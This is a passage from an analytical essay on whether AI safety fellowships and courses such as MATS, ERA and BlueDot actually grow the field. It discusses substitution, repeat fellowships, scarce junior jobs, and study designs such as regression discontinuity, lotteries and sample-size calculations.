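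A count of alumni two years later would miss how much sooner a program helped them enter the field. Researchers could measure this by recording how long participants take to find their first job in the field and comparing them with similar applicants who didn't get a place. Alumni's own estimates of the time they saved are weaker evidence, because they have to guess how long their job search would have taken without the program.

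Programmes also screen candidates, which saves employers time on tests and interviews even if it adds nobody to the field. Critics accept this and suggest asking hiring managers how much time and money they would have spent finding the same person without the programme.

Another defence is that these programmes exist for a few exceptional participants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applications for ML4Good and similar programmes thinks the best three people in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. On this view, the programme admits the other 12 partly because nobody can be sure in advance who the best three will be. A study of people near the admission cutoff would show nothing about those top three.

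Critics reply that the best people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the programme may make the most difference to those who barely got in. This is plausible, but the best people could still account for more of the total benefit. For example, if an outstanding researcher would contribute 100 units of useful work, and a programme raises their chance of entering the field from 90% to 95%, the expected gain is five units. If the programme raises the chance from 20% to 60% for someone who would contribute five units, the expected gain is two. Nobody has measured these chances, or shown that organisers can recognise exceptional people early enough for it to matter.

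Some defenders think evaluation is a distraction, because they believe the programmes obviously work or at least do no harm. Holton and Yagudin also assumed the programmes do no harm. Anyone worried about substitution would want to test that assumption, so it can't be a reason not to evaluate the programmes.

Even a perfect estimate of how many graduates owe their jobs to a programme would not show how far the field had grown, because somebody else might have filled those jobs equally well. If *E* is the number of people who got jobs because of a programme, and *r* is the share of those jobs that an equally good person would otherwise have taken, then

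people added to the field = *E* × (1 − *r*)

If *r* were 80%, BlueDot would have added four people to the field, not 20. This assumes that the people who missed out on those jobs didn't find others in AI safety. If some did, the reduction would be smaller. The estimate also leaves out graduates who start organisations, since they create jobs instead of competing for them. None of the 17 programmes has published anything about *r*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours comes closest, reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

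### People who moved away from AI safety

These records contain very little sign that taking part in a programme makes people feel excused from doing more. This is only weak evidence against that effect, because the surveys didn't ask about it and people who feel they have done their share are probably less likely to reply. But a few participants reported that a programme had reduced their involvement or might have made it less useful.

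One MATS alumnus described the experience as slightly negative because it made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and slowed their interest and involvement, though they said this was perhaps a useful realisation and not entirely MATS's fault. By their own account, participation reduced their further effort, but discouragement explains this better than moral licensing does. Another alumnus thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. A third said MATS had probably led them into technical research, and they weren't sure that was a good thing.

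After one ARENA bootcamp, 4 of the 33 participants moved straight into AI safety jobs and 24 said they were pursuing such jobs more actively. Two became less inclined to work in the field. If all of these changes were real and lasting, the bootcamp would clearly have increased commitment overall. However, most of the 24 had only expressed an intention, and people often don't follow through on such intentions. The two who became less inclined may have found out early that the work didn't suit them.

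Some alumni take jobs that could increase the risks from AI. The MATS report lists three who described themselves as working on AI capabilities, though one of them was working on start-ups meant to improve safety. Another was on a team at Anthropic that trains new models. Christopher Clay, who compiled a larger set of careers, estimates that roughly 4.5% of fellows were at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. These figures don't show whether fellowships increased or reduced the number of people in such jobs, because we don't know how many would have taken them anyway.

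### Fellowships after fellowships

Some fellows go on to do another fellowship, which may be another sign of substitution. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?* (late 2025 or early 2026), Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that he thinks could lead directly to a job. He found that 72 of them (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards, which he thought didn't seem "enormously efficient".

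| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

On a pessimistic reading, fellowships have become a substitute for jobs. They offer a stipend, interesting colleagues and a respectable answer to "What are you doing about AI?", so people may move from one fellowship to the next without taking on the long-term work the programmes are supposed to lead to. One reader wondered how many people do a second fellowship mainly for the money and would be better served by a grant.

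Others think it is normal for a career change to take more than one step. A fellowship gives people about three months of funding and mentorship, and some will need six. One reader found that about a tenth of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate.

The table fits this second reading better. ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, a difference too large to put down to chance, and MATS fellows were more likely to have done one beforehand. This is what one would expect if people use ERA as a step towards more senior programmes. If people were moving between fellowships without progressing, the before and after columns should look more alike. The totals also imply that at most 13 people, or 2%, did other fellowships both before and after, so hardly anyone appears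 to be making a career of fellowships.

But the table is also consistent with the pessimistic reading. MATS alumni might do fewer further fellowships because employers prefer to hire them, while ERA alumni who can't find jobs apply for whatever is available. Clay's figures probably also understate how often people do further fellowships, since some people in the data were still in their fellowship and people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

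He estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. People who have left the field may well be missing, because they have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. Their absence could inflate his preliminary finding that 80% of fellows still work in AI safety. He also decided quickly, and without a formal definition, who counted as working in the field. If everyone missing from the data had left, the figure would be between 27% and 40%.

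Showing substitution would also require evidence that the 72 people could have got suitable jobs. If someone turned down a permanent job for another three months as a fellow, the fellowship displaced more serious work, at least for a while. If they had no job offer, the fellowship may have kept them in the field.

### More fellows than jobs

By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. If it kept growing at its average rate since 2022, about 40% a year, it would add around 440 positions in 2026. That would be about one new position for every five graduating fellows, not counting applicants who haven't done a fellowship.

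This comparison is rough. The estimate of the field's size comes largely from a list of known organisations, so it may leave out people in universities, government and larger companies. Some fellows are students who will return to their degrees, a few do two fellowships in a year, and existing jobs also become vacant. Still, if 80% of 2,000 fellows went straight into AI safety work, they would add 1,600 people in one year, more than the estimated workforce of 2025. Either that estimate leaves out a large part of the field, or the 80% reported for earlier fellows won't hold for the much larger numbers now graduating.

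Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to hiring junior researchers. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and they described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organisations mostly hire people who can work with very little guidance, even when they could afford to pay more juniors. Some large organisations have enough supervisors but face internal limits on headcount.

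Employers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust, because a hiring mistake uses up scarce supervision. Fellowships are therefore important in hiring, though several organisations told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently. Many also expect AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they can spot the bad code that juniors tend to accept.

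The shortage of jobs mainly affects junior researchers. Organisations struggle to find research managers, experienced heads of operations, grantmakers, and policy staff who understand both the technology and how government works. Some operations jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. Most fellowships train researchers, so the field may have more graduates than it can employ and still lack suitable candidates for these other roles. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and organisations' own accounts, and there is little public data on how long vacancies stay open or why searches fail.

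If the field is short of jobs rather than willing people, a course's effect on junior researchers' motivation matters less. Suppose 500 capable people want 100 junior posts. A course that leaves 50 of them feeling they have done enough doesn't reduce the number of researchers, because employers can still fill every post, though they may lose some of the best candidates. A course that inspires another 50 applicants doesn't increase the number either, though it may improve the quality of those hired. Discouraging an experienced research manager does much more harm. If that person would have supervised four juniors, the field could lose five researchers.

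A stalled career is also poor evidence that someone lacks commitment. One MATS alumnus had spent years applying for every AI safety job that fit their circumstances and had come to doubt that they would contribute much. They found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue. Many people also reapply to MATS after being rejected. If some of them eventually take ordinary software jobs, a survey that records only their current employer will not distinguish them from graduates who lost interest.

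## How to design entry programmes, and the studies that would test them

Before anyone settles which of the three views is right, organisers have to decide whether to run another hackathon, what to put on a certificate and whom to admit. The views agree on some of these decisions and conflict on others.

| Decision | If small acts excuse people from more | If small acts lead to more | If small acts only show who already cared |
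|---|---|---|---|
| Many cheap ways in or a few costly ones | A few costly ones | Many cheap ones, each followed by a bigger request | Cheap ones to find people, costly ones to choose among them |
| Public badges or private commitments | Private | Public, since stopping is then embarrassing | No effect on commitment, but common badges tell recruiters little |
| Praise or a concrete next step | A next step, before people decide they have done their share | A next step, since someone has to ask | A next step, to see who takes it |
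| A small option beside the large one or the large one alone | The large one alone | Both | Both, if the small one is useful in itself |
| Admission by number of activities or by work produced | Work, since a list of activities may be what excuses people | Activities, if each one built commitment | Work, since it is harder to produce without caring |

### Choosing how people come in

The evidence gives little support for closing easy entry points. In the experiments, one good deed has had almost no average effect on the next, except in foot-in-the-door studies, where it made people more helpful. Gneezy and colleagues found that costly acts build more commitment than free ones, which is a reason to offer signatories something harder while continuing to collect signatures.

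Whether people come in alone or with others may matter more than how demanding the first step is. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, followed 849 students in Hong Kong. They offered a random selection of them HK$350 to attend a legal protest march in 2017 and help estimate the size of the crowd. The offer raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. A year later, with no money on offer, these students were still about 5 points more likely to march. But this later increase appeared only where at least half of the participants in the same subject and year had received the offer. Those students had made more friends who were politically active, while their political beliefs had not clearly changed. Students who got the offer almost alone were slightly less likely to march the following year, though this could be chance.

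The second march was no more demanding than the first, so the experiment shows people repeating an act but not moving on to a harder one. It is still a reason to prefer a course with a regular discussion group over the same reading done alone, and to invite several people from one university or company together.

The case for private commitments is weak, because experiments comparing public and private support conflict, and the finding that licensing needs an audience rests on eleven small results. Hiding certificates can also hurt people's job prospects. *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) reports a trial with about 880,000 people who had finished online courses on Coursera and who lacked a degree or lived in a developing country. A random half got reminders and a quick way to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile. Among the roughly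 40,000 people whose profiles the researchers could check, the reminders raised certificate sharing by 2.8 percentage points. They also raised the proportion who reported a new job within a year by one percentage point, from 17%.

That trial measured jobs, not commitment. In a field with few junior posts, a certificate may only help one graduate get a job at another's expense. Still, the benefit to the person who posts one seems real and the harm to their motivation is speculative, so organisers can reasonably let people post certificates without urging them to.

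All three views support offering participants a concrete next step rather than praise. The direct evidence is modest and comes mainly from Schumann and Klein's small study, in which students did more after hearing that their comment wasn't enough. But the advice is easy to follow and can't do much harm if the next step exists. "Consider a career in AI safety" is a poor next step when hundreds of people apply for each post. Leading discussions was a better one at Yale's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. According to McCurdy and Woodside, who wrote about the group's introductory fellowship, six former participants volunteered to lead discussions, which made room for up to 30 new people.

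It is harder to say whether to show a small option beside a large one. In the test of Giving What We Can's pledge page, a prominent small pledge seemed to put people off, but the test counted only clicks. A compromise is to ask for the large commitment first and offer the small one to those who decline. Someone ready for a fellowship then sees the application form before the weekend workshop, and someone who isn't ready can still choose the workshop. This should work tolerably well under any of the three views, although nobody has tested it in AI safety and some people will leave at the first request.

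### Choosing whom to admit

For fellowships, the evidence better supports judging applicants by their work than counting their activities. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis, found that the number of activities barely predicted which applicants MATS mentors wanted. It suggests replacing the list of activities with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, another page of the same website, calls reviewers' scores for publication record the clearest signal to keep, because they helped predict both mentors' ratings and later publications. However, the samples were small, and the predictions were tested on the same fellows used to make them, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

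The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) found something similar when it looked at 492 applicants for eight jobs. Those who said they had attended an effective altruism conference or read a book about the movement got somewhat further, but the relationship was noisy enough that CEA advises against filtering applicants strongly on such involvement.

Introductory courses can't reasonably ask beginners for a publication record, so they need a different kind of work sample. LSE's EA Society, the student group at the London School of Economics, interviewed applicants in groups of four to six. Each group discussed an article and estimated the number of piano tuners in London while a facilitator took notes. Applicants' interview scores predicted how well they later contributed to the fellowship's discussions, but written evidence of altruism, commitment and open-mindedness did not. This was one small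 cohort, and the interview closely resembled what it predicted, as a work sample is meant to.

### The cost of turning people away

An organiser who wrongly fears substitution will turn away useful small contributions. Suppose 1,000 people a year each give $50 to a safety fund, and the fund stops accepting small gifts in case they displace larger ones. It loses $50,000. The fund would break even only if one in 20 of those donors later gave an extra $1,000 because they couldn't give $50. Nothing in the research on giving suggests an effect that large. Turning away small contributions would do even more damage to an open letter, which consists entirely of them.

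People who are turned away may not come back. Yale's group used to admit about 15 people from the 22 to 40 it interviewed. McCurdy and Woodside knew of only about three rejected applicants who later became involved in any way, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Interview scores had also not predicted which participants became most engaged. The correlations in four cohorts ran from −0.23 to 0.10, though this may be partly because, as with the MATS applicants, the comparison included only people who had already been selected. The group decided to admit everyone above a basic standard and to guarantee a later place to anyone it couldn't fit in.

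Rejected applicants may have been less interested from the start, but this is less of a concern in a study of research funding by Bol and others, described in Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*. The study compared early-career scientists whose applications had nearly identical review scores. It found that 60% of those who narrowly won entered later funding competitions, compared with 40% of those who narrowly missed. If rejection by an AI safety programme has a similar effect, a very selective entry point could itself reduce serious effort.

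Fellowships should still be selective, since they depend on scarce mentors. An online course or a petition has no such limit, so its organisers need stronger evidence of substitution before turning people away.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

AI safety programmes could turn their records of rejected applicants into a comparison group with a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits those with at least 70. Eighteen months later, researchers look up who works full time on AI safety and fit the equation

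*Y* = *a* + *b*(*s* − 70) + *τD*

where *Y* is the probability of working in the field, *s* the score, and *D* is 1 for people who got in and 0 for the rest. The slope *b* allows for better applicants being more likely to succeed anyway. The jump at the cutoff, *τ*, is the effect of admission. If the probability climbs gently to 40% just below 70 and then leaps to 50%, admission added ten percentage points, because an applicant with 71 is hardly different from one with 69 in any other respect. A negative *τ* would mean that the programme drives people away.

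Controlling for application scores can change a study's conclusion. At LSE's EA Society, applicants admitted to the fellowship were 35% more likely to engage with the group, which looks like escalation, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for their scores. The sample was small and follow-up ended with the fellowship, so this doesn't prove that the fellowship had no effect, but the raw figure alone would have been misleading.

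Full-time work at 18 months is a sensible main outcome, with publication as a second, since researchers can find both without a survey. Researchers should register their definitions before seeing the data, and whoever classifies people's jobs shouldn't know who got in. Applicants supplied their details for an admissions decision, so a programme should either ask past applicants for consent or document a legitimate interest in using the records, remove names before the analysis and report no individual results. Future application forms could include a tick box for consent to research use.

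Studies of entry programmes need to follow everyone, including people who gave up. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders. Scientists who narrowly missed funding and later applied again had a higher citation impact than those who had narrowly won. But scientists whose work had gone badly were less likely to reapply, so the comparison left them out and made failure appear to help. Reviewers of the paper itself, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found that explanation convincing, and one noted that the apparent benefit seemed to come from only one of the six funders. An AI safety study that tracked only rejected applicants who tried again would have the same bias.

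Rejection may also discourage people. Those just below the cutoff would then do worse than if the programme had never existed, and *τ* would exaggerate what the programme adds. Near-misses who join a rival fellowship bias the estimate downward.

The method also measures a programme's effect only on applicants near the cutoff. A funder could use it to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not to learn what the programme did for its best fellows. And not every programme has a clean cutoff. At MATS, mentors make the final choice, so the natural comparison is between the people who received offers and the 63 or so who, according to *MATS fellow selection*, went on the waiting list.

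### A lottery among close candidates

With a lottery, researchers don't have to assume that people just above and below a cutoff are alike. A programme with 30 places might admit its 20 clearest choices and draw the other ten at random from the next 20 on the list. Some people consider this unfair to an applicant who would otherwise have got in. Supporters answer that the order of close candidates is mostly noise, and that a programme can announce the rules in advance and tell those who lose that they reached the final draw.

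The MATS data support their claim that selection is noisy. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that applications may identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth precisely is "largely guesswork". When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers, one of the two strongest had first been rated slightly above average and the other below average.

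Ryan Kidd of MATS doubts that a lottery is worth it. He says mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. MATS can't force a fellow on them, and good mentors are harder to find than good fellows. He also thinks AI may match all human abilities within only a few years, so every cohort matters. But the most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

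MATS could partly answer the objection about mentors by asking willing mentors to name two applicants they would be equally happy with, then tossing a coin to choose between them. But if 40 mentors did this in each cohort, it would take about ten cohorts to detect even a ten-point effect, so the objection about urgency is serious. It applies much less to a regression discontinuity study of past applicants, which does not change who gets a place or require waiting for new cohorts.

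Animal Advocacy Careers, a careers organisation outside AI safety, has already run randomised trials of a nine-week online course and a one-hour advice call. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes both. The organisation offered the course to 161 of 321 applicants and the call to 68 of 134, and turned the others down. Six months later, the people with an offer reported more promising changes on several measures, including career plans for the course group. However, more of the control group did not answer the final survey, and when Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data, the effects were about as large but none was statistically significant. Only 42 of the 161 finished the whole course, which would dilute any effect. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked LinkedIn profiles after 7.5 to 13 months and found the results promising, though that is a short time in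 which to change careers. Public records are less vulnerable to missing answers, so a future trial should rely on them from the start.

### A trial aimed at substitution

A direct test of whether token acts displace serious effort would randomise the token act itself. Studies of fellowship places can't show this, because a three-month fellowship isn't a token act.

Suppose 1,800 people join an AI safety mailing list and agree to take part in research. The organisers invite a random half to sign an open letter. A week later they invite everyone to a demanding course, and over the following months they send everyone the same requests to volunteer or apply for jobs. After a year, they count how many people in each half have done at least one act of serious effort from a list fixed in advance, such as volunteering for several days or starting full-time work. A lower count in the letter group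 would indicate substitution, and a higher count would indicate escalation. Equal counts would fit selection, but substitution and escalation could also be cancelling each other out.

A third group could get the same letter, but the organisers would count its members' signatures without publishing their names. Comparing the two letter groups would isolate the effect of signing publicly, and comparing each with the people who got no letter would show whether signing helped or hurt. Nobody would be refused a place, so this trial would be much easier to defend than an admission lottery.

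As in the White House petition experiment, the fair comparison is between everyone invited to sign and everyone not invited. Bursztyn and colleagues also estimated the effect of marching itself, by dividing their offer's effect on later turnout by its effect on turnout at the first march. The effects were five and ten percentage points, which suggests that about half of those whom the offer brought to the first march came back because they had marched. To test whether peers matter, organisers could also randomise whole discussion groups, so that everyone in some groups gets the letter.

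### How many people the studies need

For an 80% chance of detecting a change from one percentage to another, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, written as decimals. If 20% of people would otherwise do something costly within a year and the letter reduces that to 15%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900.

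| What the study should detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| A fall from 20% to 15% | 900 |
| The same effect on signers, when only half of those invited sign | 3,800 |
| A fall from 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| A rise from 50% to 60% | 385 |

A trial therefore needs a letter that most people will sign and a demanding act that isn't too rare. Full-time work on AI safety would be the most meaningful outcome, but if only 2% of subscribers ever do it, a drop of a quarter in that number would be nearly impossible to detect. Completing a 30-hour course or volunteering for several days is a more practical outcome. With 900 people in each group, finding no difference would rule out a fall of more than about four percentage points in the share who do it.

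Large courses could run this trial alone. BlueDot Impact trained 3,500 people in 2024, enough for three arms of 900. In 2026, it also tried a four-day event called Context Week and a weekend hackathon. It could offer such events to a random half of the people who register for its longer courses and see which half goes on to do more. If it randomised discussion groups of eight instead of individuals, it would need more people, because members of a group influence one another. With a correlation of 0.05 between members' outcomes, each arm would need about 1,200 people instead of 900 (an increase by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.05, or 1.35).

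Fellowships are too small to do the same. If half of rejected applicants enter the field anyway, a comparison of 120 fellows with 120 applicants who narrowly missed out could detect only a difference of at least about 18 percentage points. With MATS's 126 offers and 63 waiting-list places, the difference would have to be at least about 22 points. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because scores and admission are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. When scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs four times as many people as a lottery, so with 120 on each side it could detect only a difference of at least about 36 points. A programme that raised its fellows' chances of entering the field from 50% to 65% would be doing very well, but its own study would probably find no significant effect.

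Fellowships would have to pool their data, using the same definition of working in AI safety and measuring each applicant's distance from their own programme's cutoff. The six research funders did something similar through a secure shared platform. To detect a ten-point effect, AI safety programmes would need about 1,500 applicants on each side of their cutoffs with regression discontinuity, or 385 if they compared only near-identical candidates and assumed they were equally good. The result would be an average across fellowships, which could hide differences between them, such as one bringing people into the field and another putting them off.
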